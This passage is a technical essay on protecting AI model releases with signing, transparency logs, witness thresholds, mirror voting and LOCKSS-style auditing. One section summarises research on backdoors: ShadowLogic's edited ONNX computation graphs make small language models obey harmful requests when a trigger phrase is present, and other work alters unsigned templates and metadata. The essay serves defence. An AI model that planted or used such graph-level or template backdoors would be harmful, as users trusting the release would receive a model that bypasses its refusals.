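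A log also cannot efficiently prove that something is absent. Entries appear in order of arrival, so a publisher checking whether anyone has logged a second file under its name must read the entire log or trust someone who has. A verifiable map makes lookups easy. It hashes a name and uses the 256 bits of the result as directions through an enormous tree, left or right at each level, so every possible name has one fixed place. A user who looked up a model's name would receive its current digest with a proof, or a proof that the place is empty. However, according to Hicks, proving that a tree sorted by name has only grown takes far more data. Certificate Transparency's guide describes combining the two structures by writing each change to a log before applying it to the map.

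A log entry for a large file contains only its digest. Al-Bassam and Meiklejohn (2017) propose a log for software packages in *Contour* and note that certificates take up kilobytes while software can run to gigabytes, too much for every log to store. Model weights pose the same difficulty. A publisher who finds an unfamiliar signature under its own identity knows that something is wrong without seeing the file. Anyone else can't judge what the digest stands for unless somebody publishes the file.

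### The split view

All these proofs check entries against a root, so they protect users only if everyone has the same root. Suppose the operator of the eight-entry log is working with an attacker. The operator publishes a log with the genuine d7, but shows one victim a version that replaces d7 with x, an entry for a doctored model. The operator signs both roots.

The victim asks for an inclusion proof for x and gets a valid one. If the victim had saved the six-entry tree head, the consistency proof also succeeds, because the first six entries are the same in both versions. The publisher's monitor reads the public version and finds nothing unusual, although the victim's software has accepted a file that the publisher will never see. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their specification doesn't solve this problem, and say that users must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party.

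After the attack, the operator must serve the victim a private version of the log indefinitely, because the victim's root and the public root represent different histories and no consistency proof can connect them. If the victim ever obtains a public tree head, the deception fails. Chuat and colleagues observe that two inconsistent signed tree heads are the only perfect evidence against an operator. If the two heads are for trees of the same size, anyone can see the fault at once, because the roots differ and both carry the operator's signature.

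Heads of different sizes are harder to use as evidence. The victim must ask the operator for a consistency proof, and if the operator doesn't reply, the reason may be a broken server. An invalid proof isn't conclusive either, because operators don't sign proofs and whoever passed it on could have altered it.

Hicks reports a formal proof by Chase and Meiklejohn that Certificate Transparency has three properties: an operator can't show inconsistent versions of the log without being detected, nobody can frame an honest operator, and a broken promise leaves evidence. The first property requires users and monitors to compare what they have seen, so the proof is compatible with the warning from Laurie and colleagues. The specification doesn't say how users and monitors would make that comparison.

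### Gossip between users

Gossip means users and monitors pass tree heads to one another. In the scheme that Chuat and colleagues propose, a browser attaches its most recent tree head to ordinary requests to websites. The website's server stores it and passes it to other visitors, so a tree head made for one victim can reach people who have seen the public version. Browsers exchange tree heads rather than the promises attached to certificates, because each promise belongs to one certificate and would reveal a site the user had visited.

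Once a party has checked that the largest tree it has seen extends the smaller ones, it needs to keep only the largest tree head, because any conflict with a smaller tree will also show up against the larger one. In a second version of the scheme, parties send two tree heads together with the proof that connects them, so the recipient can check the proof without contacting the log. If the two signed heads conflict, only the operator can be at fault.

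Dahlberg and colleagues reported in 2018 that no gossip system was in wide use, despite several proposals. Their own design would have routers and other network equipment copy tree heads as they pass and check them later from a location that the log's operator can't recognise. It works only if tree heads travel unencrypted, and most internet traffic is moving towards encryption. Google Chrome takes a more centralised approach, in which Google runs random tests to check that each log is append-only and consistent from every point of view. These tests make a careless split view risky, but an operator who can recognise them could answer them honestly while showing others a different version of the log.

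Gossip has a more basic limitation, because it detects a split view only after the victim has accepted the file. Al-Bassam and Meiklejohn consider this tolerable where the victim can still communicate and the operator fears punishment, but they argue that neither condition is safe to assume for software. An attacker who controls the victim's connection can block gossip until the victim's device stops trying to send it, and a malicious package can switch gossip off once installed. Malicious code that comes with a model could also switch it off. Weights in a plain data format can't do this, but a user who has already acted on a backdoored model's output gains little from a later warning.

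### Witnesses who countersign

Witnesses prevent a split view before the user accepts anything. A witness stores the last root and entry count it approved for each log. When the operator publishes a new tree head, the witness requests and checks a consistency proof from the old root to the new one, then countersigns the new head and saves it in place of the old one. The witness never reads the entries, so its work stays small even if the log holds a billion of them.

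In the eight-entry example, a witness that has countersigned the public root will refuse to countersign the victim's root, because no proof connects the two. If the victim's software rejects any tree head without enough countersignatures, the operator can't get it to accept the victim's root. The countersignatures arrive with the tree head, so the software doesn't need to contact the witnesses to check them. Even an attacker who controls the victim's entire network connection can't forge them.

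The publisher's monitor must also reject tree heads that lack witness countersignatures. Otherwise, a dishonest log operator could have witnesses countersign the false version for the victim and show the monitor a public version without countersignatures. The victim and the monitor must also rely on the same witnesses, or at least on overlapping groups.

Al-Bassam and Meiklejohn accept that witnesses work, but object that they are hard to coordinate, because somebody has to choose them and keep out an attacker who registers many under different names. *Contour* avoids the need to choose witnesses by putting roots into Bitcoin's ledger, which is very expensive to fork. One 235-byte transaction can represent any number of packages, and the researchers estimated that covering Debian's software repository would cost under $17 a day at 2017 prices. However, users then depend on Bitcoin's miners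 and on getting an honest view of Bitcoin's network.

### Signing and logging a model

The system closest to Certificate Transparency for AI models combines OpenSSF Model Signing, a tool and file format, with Sigstore's certificates and log. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, say that it handles any model format and any size. A release goes through five steps:

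1. The publisher's software computes a digest for each file in the model's folder and puts the digests in a list.
2. The publisher, or the automated process that trained the model, obtains one of Sigstore's short-lived certificates, which lasts just long enough to sign one model.
3. The software signs the list, and Sigstore's log records the signature with the certificate.
4. The publisher uploads the signature, the certificate and the log's inclusion proof alongside the model.
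5. The user's software recomputes the digests, compares them with the list, and checks the signature, the signer's identity and the inclusion proof.

The log entry also keeps a signature usable for years. The certificate has expired by the time a user checks the model, but the entry shows that the publisher signed while the certificate was valid.

| | Website certificates | Signed models |
|---|---|---|
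| Who vouches for the item | A certificate authority | The publisher |
| What the log records | The certificate | A signature on the list of digests, and the signer's certificate |
| What accompanies the item | Signed promises to log it | An inclusion proof |
| What rejects unlogged items | The browser, automatically | Verification software, if the user runs it |
| Who needs to read the log | The domain's owner | The person or company named as signer |

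The table omits an important difference between browsers and model downloads. A browser gets the name to look for from the domain the user typed or clicked on, but a model's repository name doesn't determine who should sign it, so the user has to learn the expected login from some other source. Adoption is also a problem, and measurements of model hosts show its extent.

Sigstore proposes that hosts verify signatures at upload and display the result, so that users can choose to rely on the host. This would catch a file damaged or replaced on its way to the host, but it would not protect against an intruder who controls the host.

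Logging does not stop a rogue insider with access to the signing login from releasing models as if the company had signed them, although Sigstore says it does. The signature is valid, just as it would be if a thief had stolen the login, and the log only gives the company a chance to notice.

Besides Sigstore's certificates, the tool accepts ordinary key pairs and self-signed certificates. These produce signatures in the same format, but an ordinary key pair creates no public record of what its owner has signed. Maruseac and colleagues recommend checking signatures whenever a model changes hands: at upload to a host, before deployment, and before anyone builds another model from it. They plan to extend signing to datasets.

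### What the list of digests must cover

These guarantees protect only the files whose digests are on the list, and publishers often sign only the weights. Research from 2025 and 2026 measured how much an attacker can change a model's behaviour by editing the other files.

*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* tests this on fifteen language and image models, with harmless alterations such as an inserted banner. The altered behaviour appeared in 90% to 100% of cases without any defence, and in 73% to 82% when signatures covered the weights or packages but not the templates and metadata. These partial signatures did not cover the altered files, so signing can't explain the drop. The paper attributes imperfect scores to differences in formatting and filtering.

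In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) found the same weakness in the computation graph, the sequence of operations that a model performs with its weights. Formats such as ONNX, which developers use to move models between different software, store this sequence as data that anyone with the file can edit. In tests, edited graphs made two small language models comply with 62% and 70% of harmful requests when a trigger phrase was present, whereas the original models had refused them all. The edits slowed responses by only about 1% and would not have changed a checksum of the weights.

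Signing the whole release, which protects templates, also protects the graph in an ONNX file, because an ordinary digest of the complete file covers it. The graph is unprotected when a tool hashes only the weights inside the file, or when the publisher signs only a separate weights file.

The usual objection to strict signing is that people have good reasons to edit templates, and it would reject every harmless correction. *Conjunctive Poisoning* tries ignoring trivial differences, such as spacing, before computing the digest, but reports that strict rules block harmless edits while loose rules may let through edits that change the meaning. For a published release, it seems better to keep the digest exact and have the publisher sign a new version after each correction. Signing takes little effort, and the log then holds a dated record of every change. Someone who edits a template for private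 use can keep the publisher's signature for the other files and take responsibility for the edited one.

Schulz and colleagues also want a public registry of graph hashes for trusted releases, which organisations could regularly compare with the models they run. If one organisation kept the registry, it could quietly change an entry, as the owner of the web page at the start of this section could. Storing the hashes in a transparency log would remove that weakness.

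Even with a complete list, the verifying software has to reject files that aren't on it as well as files that don't match it, or an attacker could add a script. The list also doesn't protect code stored outside the release. If a signed configuration file tells the loading software to fetch code from another repository by name, the signature remains valid when that code changes. The publisher can protect the code by copying it into the release or by specifying the other repository's exact commit hash.

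## How many colluding parties a vote can withstand

A user who relies on several mirrors or witnesses should expect some of them to be dishonest, hacked or mistaken. The number of bad parties the user can tolerate depends on whether the goal is to notice a change, identify the original version or recover it.

### Noticing, deciding and repairing

One honest party is enough to reveal a change. If nineteen mirrors report one digest and the twentieth reports another, something is wrong, and the user can stop before loading the file. But an attacker who controls the user's connection can drop the dissenting reply, and a user who counts only the replies that arrive will then see agreement. The user's software should therefore treat a missing reply as a failure, and mirrors should sign their replies so that nobody on the connection can forge them.

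Some safety systems only detect that two programs disagree. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes two from the 1980s. The Airbus A310 airliner runs two separately written programs to control its wing flaps. If their outputs differ by more than a set amount, the system disconnects after a short delay and the crew follow backup procedures. On railways around Gothenburg in Sweden, a disagreement between two programs turns the signals red. Neither system has to work out which program is wrong, because it has a safe state to fall back on. A user whose digests don't match usually has a safe option too, which is not to use the file.

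To decide which version is the original, the user must either assume that most of the parties are right or have a reference that they trust more than the vote, such as a digest signed by the publisher. A user with such a reference doesn't need to count mirrors.

A bad copy can be repaired only if somebody has kept the whole file. A log can't supply it, since it holds only digests. If the user has a trusted digest, one intact copy is enough, even from a disreputable source. Repairing automatically by majority vote is risky, because a wrong majority will overwrite the good copies.

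### The overlap between two groups of signers

Suppose a user's software accepts a log's state only if k of n witnesses have countersigned it. To show two users conflicting states (a split view), the log's operator needs k signatures on each state, or 2k in total from only n witnesses. At least 2k − n witnesses must therefore have signed both. An honest witness never does that, because it signs only a state that extends the last one it signed. So a split view is impossible while fewer than 2k − n witnesses are dishonest.

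With ten witnesses and a threshold of seven, the two states need fourteen signatures. At least four witnesses must therefore sign twice, so the rule withstands three dishonest witnesses. With a threshold of six, two double signers are enough, so the rule withstands only one dishonest witness.

An attacker may need fewer than k dishonest witnesses to defeat these rules, because honest witnesses supply most of the signatures. The operator shows one state to half of the honest witnesses and another state to the rest, and each group signs in good faith. Under a five-of-eight rule, two dishonest witnesses sign both states and three honest witnesses sign each one, so both states get the five signatures they need. Niels Möller worked through this case on the mailing list of Sigsum, an open-source project for transparency logs.

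The user's witnesses must also overlap with those of the publisher's monitor, and a partial overlap may not be enough. Suppose the user and the monitor each list ten witnesses and require seven signatures, but only six witnesses appear on both lists. The operator can get the four witnesses only on the user's list and three of the shared ones to sign the state shown to the user. The other three shared witnesses and the four only on the monitor's list sign the conflicting state. No witness signs both states, so the split view works even if every witness is honest.

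### What a higher threshold costs

A higher threshold withstands more dishonest witnesses but tolerates fewer offline ones. The last column below assumes that all ten witnesses are willing to sign and that each is online 90% of the time, independently of the others.

| Signatures required, out of 10 | Dishonest witnesses withstood | Witnesses that can be missing | Chance that enough are online |
|---|---|---|---|
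| 6 | 1 | 4 | 99.8% |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 98.7% |
| 8 | 5 | 2 | 93.0% |
| 9 | 7 | 1 | 73.6% |
| 10 | 9 | 0 | 34.9% |

Dishonest witnesses can also block new releases by refusing to sign. With ten witnesses and a threshold of seven, releases can continue despite three refusals, but no more. Möller shows that a rule requiring k of n signatures can withstand n − k dishonest witnesses, whether they sign twice or refuse to sign, only if k is more than two-thirds of n. The smallest such rule that withstands even one dishonest witness is three of four.

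*Think Global, Act Local* (2020), which proposes a witness protocol and proves it secure, reaches the same seven-of-ten rule. It also calculates how reliable the honest witnesses must be. If the three dishonest witnesses stay silent, the other seven must be online all the time. If each were online 90% of the time, all seven would be online together only 48% of the time.

The researchers considered perfect uptime unrealistic, so they simulated networks with fewer dishonest witnesses than the maximum the vote can withstand. With a quarter of the witnesses dishonest and the rest online at least 90% of the time, a log needed about three seconds to collect enough signatures, because it often had to ask again. With an eighth dishonest, it took less than half a second. A delay of seconds doesn't matter for a model release, and only the publisher has to wait if the signatures are distributed with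 the file. A witness that shuts down permanently is a more serious problem, because it counts as one of the failures the vote can tolerate until somebody updates the witness list in every user's software.

### Asking a sample of mirrors

A user who wants to check a download may not want to contact every mirror. Suppose there are n mirrors, m of them collude to confirm a doctored file, and the user picks s at random. The user is fooled if every mirror asked is a colluder, and the chance of that is

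C(m, s) / C(n, s)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With twenty mirrors, eight colluders and a sample of three, it is 56/1,140, or 4.9%. With a sample of five it is 56/15,504, or 0.36%.

These figures are for noticing a problem. A user who settles disagreements by majority vote within the sample does far worse:

| Mirrors asked, out of 20 with 8 colluding | Every mirror asked is a colluder | Colluders are a majority of those asked |
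|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 4.9% | 34% |
| 5 | 0.36% | 30% |
| 9 | 0% | 20% |

A user who samples five mirrors will almost always learn that something is wrong, but a majority vote would choose the doctored file in three cases out of ten. If the copies in a small sample differ, the user should therefore check the publisher's signature, a log or the remaining mirrors. If the user checked all twenty mirrors here, the twelve honest ones would outvote the eight colluders.

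The formula holds only if the user chooses sources at random. Download tools often pick the fastest mirror or the first on a list, and an attacker can arrange to be both. The colluders might also give the false answer only to their victim. To counter this, the user could ask again from a place the colluders can't recognise, as Dahlberg and colleagues propose for logs. This could be done from another network or through an anonymity service such as Tor, which sends traffic along unpredictable routes.

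### One attacker under many names

A user who counts twenty mirrors needs to know that twenty different parties run them. Douceur argues in *The Sybil Attack* that users of an open network can practically never know this unless a trusted authority vouches for each party's identity. The paper's title is now the usual name for one attacker posing as many participants.

Douceur starts from the fact that a stranger on a network is known only through the messages they send. The only direct way to show that two names belong to two parties is to set a task that a single party couldn't manage, such as storing a large amount of data for each name. Even then, an attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as ten. If the tests happen at different times, the attacker can reuse the same equipment for any number of names. Asking accepted participants to vouch for newcomers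 doesn't solve the problem either, because if three vouchers are enough, three attackers can admit any number of false names.

If the attacker in the example above registers forty more mirrors, there will be forty-eight colluding mirrors and twelve honest ones. The chance that a random sample of five contains only colluding mirrors then rises from 0.36% to 31%.

The disk space a large dataset takes up doesn't stop one party from posing as many mirrors. A mirror that only reports digests doesn't have to keep the file, and one disk can serve downloads under fifty names. Douceur suggests encrypting the data with a different key for each participant and repeatedly requesting random excerpts, so that fifty names need fifty disks, but one party could still own all fifty.

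That leaves an authority to decide which names count. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* sorted 90 papers that mention the problem and found that about half either recommended certified identities or offered no solution. Libraries in the LOCKSS network, which check each other's copies of electronic journals, instead try to make false identities take more time and effort to use. For model releases, a short list of named institutions seems practical, since ten or twenty are enough, but users then have to trust whoever writes the list.

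### Parties that share an owner, a machine or a supplier

Named parties can still depend on each other. At a 2017 meeting about the logs that record website certificates, participants noted that two log operators might be linked through their company, the governments with influence over it, their software, or their infrastructure, including the staff who can reach the machines, according to notes by Messeri (2017), *Log diversity requirements group at the CT policy days*. Mozilla's rule for short-lived certificates, like Chrome's, requires only that the log operators be distinct (Wilson, 2025, *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy*). Two operators in the same country running the same software would satisfy it.

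Early witness networks have the same weakness, as their operators acknowledge. *Named policies for Sigsum* (Rudberg, 2026) describes the first ready-made rule that the project published for real use. Its three witnesses belong to three companies with the same parent company, and two of those companies also run the rule's two logs. A log operator's own witness is no check on that operator. Under a two-of-three rule, the operator could get two conflicting states of its log approved without any other witness colluding, because its own witness would sign both states and each of the other two witnesses would sign a different one.

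A log and its witness can share a machine as well as an owner. According to Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness*, the company runs a test witness in the same process as its test certificate logs, on the machine that also hosts its production logs. This is harmless for testing, but with a production witness it would let one break-in reach both the log and the witness.

Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes fifteen small witness devices held by trusted custodians around the world. One team, TrustFabric, is responsible for all of them, and the post calls for more independent operators. A participant on the Sigsum list suggested requiring signatures from eight of the fifteen. Möller replied that the log and one compromised device could then produce a split view, because seven honest devices would sign each side and the compromised one would sign both. He still accepted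 the rule as a starting point. The easiest attack is probably a malicious software update, which could take over all fifteen devices as easily as one, so a higher threshold would not stop it.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of ten witnesses has a 5% chance of being compromised, independently of the others. A seven-of-ten rule fails when four or more are compromised, which has a chance of about 0.1%. Adding a 1% chance of a bad update that compromises all ten raises the chance of failure to about 1.1%, nearly all of it from the update. Raising the threshold to nine makes the risk from independent compromises negligible but does not reduce the 1% risk from the update.

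The fifteen devices still protect against other threats, because a thief or a court order that reaches one custodian gets only one device. The user therefore has to count parties separately for each threat. There are fifteen against theft, but perhaps only one against a bad update.

### Separate efforts that go wrong together

Parties with no owner or supplier in common can still make the same mistake. The best-known evidence is an experiment that Knight and Leveson published in 1986. Engineers had proposed having several teams write the same program and taking a majority vote on the output, assuming that the teams' errors would be unrelated. Knight and Leveson asked students at two American universities to write a missile-defence program from one specification, without discussing it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests, and 27 programs then ran on a million random inputs.

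Of the 27 programs, six never failed, and every one was right more than 99% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed together. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives 127 as the number expected if the errors were unrelated. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities shared faults, so common teaching doesn't explain them. Some parts of the problem were harder, and different people made mistakes in the same places. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers.

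Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. Using several vendors' models and three programming languages, they obtained 48 programs that passed the entry tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their errors were unrelated. Many had made the same geometrical mistake about the smallest circle that contains three points. Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. If the errors had been unrelated, the average group of three would have failed less than once per million.

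Knight and Leveson warn that their result may not apply to other programs. It has little bearing on plain copying, because computing a digest requires no judgement and a mistake would show up at once as a mismatch. The result matters more for the software that witnesses and users run to check proofs. Rebuild checks have a similar weakness by design. People who want identical files generally have to run the same version of the same conversion program, so a backdoor in that program could appear in every rebuild.

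A vote among separately written programs gave the wrong result in February 2025 on Holesky, a test network for the Ethereum blockchain. Computers called validators vote on each new block of transactions. EtherWorld's *Aftermath of Holesky Testnet Incident* reports that three separately developed programs, Geth, Nethermind and Besu, had the wrong address for one contract and accepted an invalid block. Two others, Erigon and Reth, rejected it, but most validators ran the faulty programs. ChainSafe's *Lodestar Holesky Rescue Retrospective* says the company had set up all its validators with Geth, so they all voted with the wrong majority.

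The vote also made the repair harder. According to Sigma Prime's *The Pectra Holesky Incident*, the company's software treated a block that a large majority had voted for as settled and ignored any chain that didn't include it. The software couldn't return to the correct chain until developers added a way to mark the bad block as invalid. Nobody had attacked the network. People identified the right chain by checking the address against its published value, which served as a trusted reference, as a signed digest would.

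A good track record cannot prove that parties are independent. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible amount of testing can show that separate programs fail independently at the very low failure rates that safety-critical systems need. Collusion is even harder to test for, because colluding mirror operators can give correct answers for years until they choose to deceive someone.

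### Mirrors that copied after the change

Honest mirrors that copied a file after the change give the same answers as colluders, so the same formula applies. If twelve of twenty mirrors copied the file after the change, a random sample of three misses the change 19% of the time and a sample of five misses it 5% of the time. Checking all twenty reveals the disagreement, but a majority vote then picks the altered file by twelve to eight.

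A comparison needs the date of each copy as well as its digest. Eight matching copies made before the copies began to disagree are better evidence of the original than any number made later. A mirror that refreshes every night and keeps only the newest version destroys this evidence. Keeping a dated list of the digests it received would take almost no space and would show which night the file changed.

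The dates must also be trustworthy, since an attacker who controls a mirror can backdate its list. The mirror's operator can prevent this by entering each digest in a witnessed transparency log when making the copy. The log's signed state then shows that the digest existed by that time, even if somebody later takes over the mirror.

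## Simulated attacks on libraries that check each other's copies

A logged digest shows which file a mirror received on a given night, but not whether the mirror still holds that file a year later. Research libraries have worked on this problem since the late 1990s, because they mostly rent access to electronic journals and could lose an article if the publisher closed or edited its website. LOCKSS ("Lots of Copies Keep Stuff Safe") is a Stanford University project whose software lets each library keep its own copy of a journal and regularly compare it with other libraries' copies.

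The designers assumed that no trustworthy reference digest would exist, because publishers didn't sign their articles and a signing key might leak over several decades. The libraries therefore rely on each other's copies. According to LOCKSS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, this takes at least three copies, because if there are only two and they differ, nobody can tell which one has changed.

### One poll, step by step

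A poll covers one unit of content, typically a year's issues of one journal. The numbers in the steps below come from *Preserving Peer Replicas By Rate-Limited Sampled Voting* (Maniatis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2003), and the form of the vote comes from *Enhancing the LOCKSS Digital Preservation Technology* (Rosenthal, Vargas and colleagues, 2015).

1. About every three months, one library (the poller) picks 20 others at random from a list of libraries it has recently dealt with. These are the voters.
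2. The poller sends each voter a new random number, Np.
3. Each voter generates a random number of its own, Nv. For every file in the unit it computes H(Np || Nv || content), where H is a hash function, and sends back Nv and the hashes.
4. The poller repeats the calculation on its own copy, once for each voter, and counts the votes that match.

The poller needs at least ten votes and accepts a result only if no more than three are in the minority. With ten votes, if seven or more match its copy, it keeps that copy and waits for the next poll. If three or fewer match, it assumes its copy is damaged, fetches a replacement from a voter that disagreed, checks that the replacement fits that voter's vote, and counts the votes again. If four, five or six match, the software raises an alarm and leaves the decision to the library's staff. With 20 votes, anything from four to 16 matches raises the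 alarm.

The alarm works because accidents and attacks split the vote differently. A failing disk damages one copy, so that library loses its own poll almost unanimously and other libraries' polls barely change. A poll is close only if several copies have changed in the same way, which suggests that somebody changed them deliberately. After a close poll, staff compare copies with the other libraries and look for the cause. Requiring a near-unanimous vote also makes automatic repair much safer than requiring only a simple majority.

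### Why each poll needs fresh random numbers

Suppose a mirror stored a model's SHA-256 digest two years ago and has since lost the file, or an intruder has replaced it. If someone asks for the digest, the mirror can return the stored value, which is correct but doesn't show whether the file on its disk is intact. If someone instead asks for the hash of a new random number joined to the file, the mirror can't prepare the answer in advance and has to read the whole file.

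The voter's own number also prevents the poller from reusing an old result, according to CLOCKSS, an archive of scholarly publications that runs on LOCKSS software. The poller must hash its own copy again for every vote, so each poll also checks the poller's disk. In a later version, which Rosenthal and colleagues call a symmetric poll, the voter sends an additional random number and the poller returns a hash made with it, so both sides prove that they hold the content.

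A correct answer shows that the mirror could read the right file at that moment, but not that it gives the same file to people who download from it. An attacker who keeps both the genuine and the doctored file can use the genuine one to answer every challenge and send victims the doctored one. For a user who wants to check a download, a fresh hash is no better evidence than an ordinary digest from an honest mirror. The challenge is useful to people who rely on the mirror to supply a good copy later.

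### A patient attacker in the 2003 simulations

Maniatis and colleagues simulated 1,000 libraries that all held the same journal volume, and an attacker who wanted to replace it everywhere without raising an alarm. At the start of each run, the attacker instantly took over 1% to 40% of the libraries, as a computer worm might by exploiting a flaw in their software. The attacker also had unlimited computing power, as many false names as it needed, perfect copies of both the original and the replacement, and exact knowledge of the voting rules.

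The hostile libraries behaved well for up to 20 simulated years, except when they nominated other libraries. Voters nominate libraries to the poller, which asks some of them for a vote that doesn't count and adds those whose votes match the poll's result to its list. The hostile libraries nominated only each other, so their share of honest libraries' lists grew.

The attack phase then lasted until the first alarm, or at most ten years. Hostile libraries voted for the false version only when the poll would receive at least ten votes, hostile voters outnumbered honest ones, and no more than three honest libraries were voting. In every other poll they voted for the genuine version and stayed hidden.

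The middle column of the table below gives a separate calculation of how often such a poll would occur if all 20 invited libraries voted. The last column comes from the simulations.

| Hostile share of honest libraries' lists when the attack begins | Chance that a given poll is safe to attack | Runs with no alarm in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.005% | 32.2% |
| 45% | 0.03% | 26.3% |
| 50% | 0.13% | 11.7% |
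| 55% | 0.5% | 0% |

The runs without an alarm were those in which the attacker damaged very few copies. Damaging more copies made discovery more likely, because an honest library that has accepted the false version doesn't know it is false. It votes for that version in every poll, even when the attacker votes for the genuine one, and the split vote raises an alarm.

The researchers called damage irrecoverable once more than half of all libraries were hostile or held the false version. This never happened when the attacker began with 34% of the libraries or fewer, and it happened in at most 12% of runs when the attacker began with 35% or more. An attacker that began with 8% needed more than 16 years to fill 40% of the honest libraries' lists and another year to damage a further 0.8% of copies. When the attacker began with 34%, the attack raised a reader's chance of getting a false copy by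 at most 2.7 percentage points, beyond the chance due to the copies the attacker controlled from the start.

These results depend on churn, the share of its voter list that a library refills after each poll from a fixed list of institutions its staff know personally. The figures above are for 10% churn. At 4%, irrecoverable damage became possible once the attacker controlled about 23% of the libraries. A protocol that found all its voters through other voters would have done even worse, so some of the protection comes from relationships outside the network.

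Rate limits explain why unlimited computing power helped the attacker so little. A library's copy can change only during a poll that the library itself calls, and it calls about four a year whatever anyone else does. If the attacker holds a third of the network, the remaining 667 libraries call about 2,670 polls a year. If the attacker also holds half the places on their lists and all 20 voters take part, it could safely attack only three or four of those polls. False names also gain influence slowly, since each must cast a correct trial vote and then wait for a later poll. Each vote requires a proof of computing work, so keeping thousands of names active takes a lot of computation.

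Frequent false alarms would make the alarm useless. With no attacker and each copy suffering unnoticed damage once in five years, an alarm sounded somewhere in the simulated network every 44 days on average. Any single library would see one about every 120 years. Real damage was far rarer than the simulation assumed, with one error affecting polls in more than 200 machine-years of testing.

The simulations favored the attacker in most respects, but not all. The attacker took over libraries only at the start, not in the decades that followed, and didn't impersonate honest voters by interfering with their connections. Maniatis and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that the attacker's strategy is the best one.

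### Attacks that stop the auditing

An attacker can also do harm by keeping honest libraries from voting. When half the lists are hostile, 17% of polls are safe to attack if only ten votes arrive, compared with 0.13% if all 20 do. Even an attacker with no false version to plant can block polls long enough for ordinary disk damage to build up unrepaired.

The 2003 design was vulnerable to attacks that kept libraries busy. *Attrition Defenses for a Peer-to-Peer Digital Preservation System* (Giuli, Maniatis and colleagues, 2005) reports that about 50 hostile computers could stop a network of 1,000 from checking and repairing its copies. An honest poller had to find at least ten voters who were all free at the same time, whereas the attacker could invite libraries into pointless polls one by one. Making the libraries slightly busier was enough to leave honest pollers without a quorum.

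The new design lets a poller collect votes one at a time over the whole three months. Each library tracks the votes it exchanges with others and readily accepts invitations from those that have cast as many votes in its polls as it has cast in theirs. It randomly discards 90% of invitations from strangers and 80% from libraries that owe it votes. After accepting one invitation from either group, it refuses any more from both groups for 24 hours. An honest newcomer can bypass these limits if a library that has just cast a valid vote introduces it.

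The third defence makes the sender of a request do more computing work than the request will cause. A poller must prove it has done this work before a voter starts hashing, and must later return a receipt that it can produce only by checking the vote.

Giuli and colleagues simulated 100 honest libraries for two years. Each held up to 600 half-gigabyte journal volumes and called a poll on each volume every three months. The table gives the results for the largest collections when the attacker targeted every library.

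| Attack | Damaged copies per 10,000, on average | Load on each library's computer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 9% |
| Worthless invitations for two years | 5.9 | 11% |
| Properly paid-for invitations for two years | 6.2 | 21% |
| All communication cut for 180 days at a time, with 30-day breaks | 35 | Two to three times normal during the breaks |

In the third row, the attacker did about as much computing as all the defenders together and barely affected the copies. Cutting the network connections did more harm, but more than 99.6% of copies were still intact. The connections had to be cut for over 30 days at a time to slow polling tenfold. The libraries needed spare capacity to absorb the extra load, which is easier for an archive to maintain than for a busy web service.

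The study leaves a large gap because it didn't simulate an attacker who wears the libraries down first and then plants a false version. The simulated attacker stayed outside the network, and honest libraries never asked hostile ones to vote. The researchers list the combined attack as future work.

### How CLOCKSS runs the polls

Real networks are quite different from the simulated one. Rosenthal and colleagues counted nearly 150 libraries in the global LOCKSS network in 2015. LOCKSS describes closed networks, whose members all know each other, as the most typical kind, and CLOCKSS is one of these. *Pathways to Preservation* (Frazer, Cox and Petrich, 2026) reports that CLOCKSS has 12 sites, each storing about 300 terabytes, and holds 62.3 million journal articles.

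CLOCKSS first compares copies before long-term storage begins. Servers at Rice, Indiana and Stanford universities each take in what the publisher supplies, and CLOCKSS checks that their copies are identical. The matching content becomes the authoritative version, which the 12 sites then collect. This check would catch an error on one server or a different file sent to one of them, but not a change the publisher had already made.

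CLOCKSS sites then poll each other. Documentation from the mid-2010s gives an average of one poll per copy every 100 days, or about one every eight days across 12 copies. In a sample of more than 40,000 completed polls, the vast majority showed complete agreement, and CLOCKSS attributes most of the others to sites that were still collecting material. A site repairs a damaged copy from the original source if that is still available, or from another site that has proved it holds the content.

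CLOCKSS leaves out the defences against false names because each site must present a certificate to connect. Polls therefore need far fewer resources, but security depends more on whoever controls the certificates and the machines. LOCKSS's *Preservation Principles* warns that staff with administrative control over every copy threaten all of them at once. Yet Rosenthal and colleagues describe the 12 CLOCKSS machines as centrally administered.

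CLOCKSS responds that each site has its own protections and that the system withstood penetration tests with some security layers removed. It also reports that the Stanford team patched every affected machine on the day a serious Linux flaw became public. Fast patching is valuable, but it shows that one team can change the software at all 12 sites. The sites therefore have the same weakness as the 15 witness devices that a single team maintains.

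### What it would cost to audit a large model

The largest units in CLOCKSS are about 500 gigabytes, as big as many large model releases. In the 2005 simulations, a library's entire collection was 300 gigabytes. The estimates below are for one 500-gigabyte model and assume a hard disk that reads 200 megabytes a second, a processor core that hashes 500 megabytes a second, and a network connection of one gigabit a second.

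| Task | Time |
|---|---|
| Read the model from disk once | 42 minutes |
| Hash it once on one core | 17 minutes |
| Check ten votes, each with its own random number, on one core | 2.8 hours |
| Call a poll of 20 voters with the 2003 proofs of work | 48 hours |
| Download a complete replacement | 67 minutes |
| Replace one damaged 5-gigabyte file | 40 seconds |

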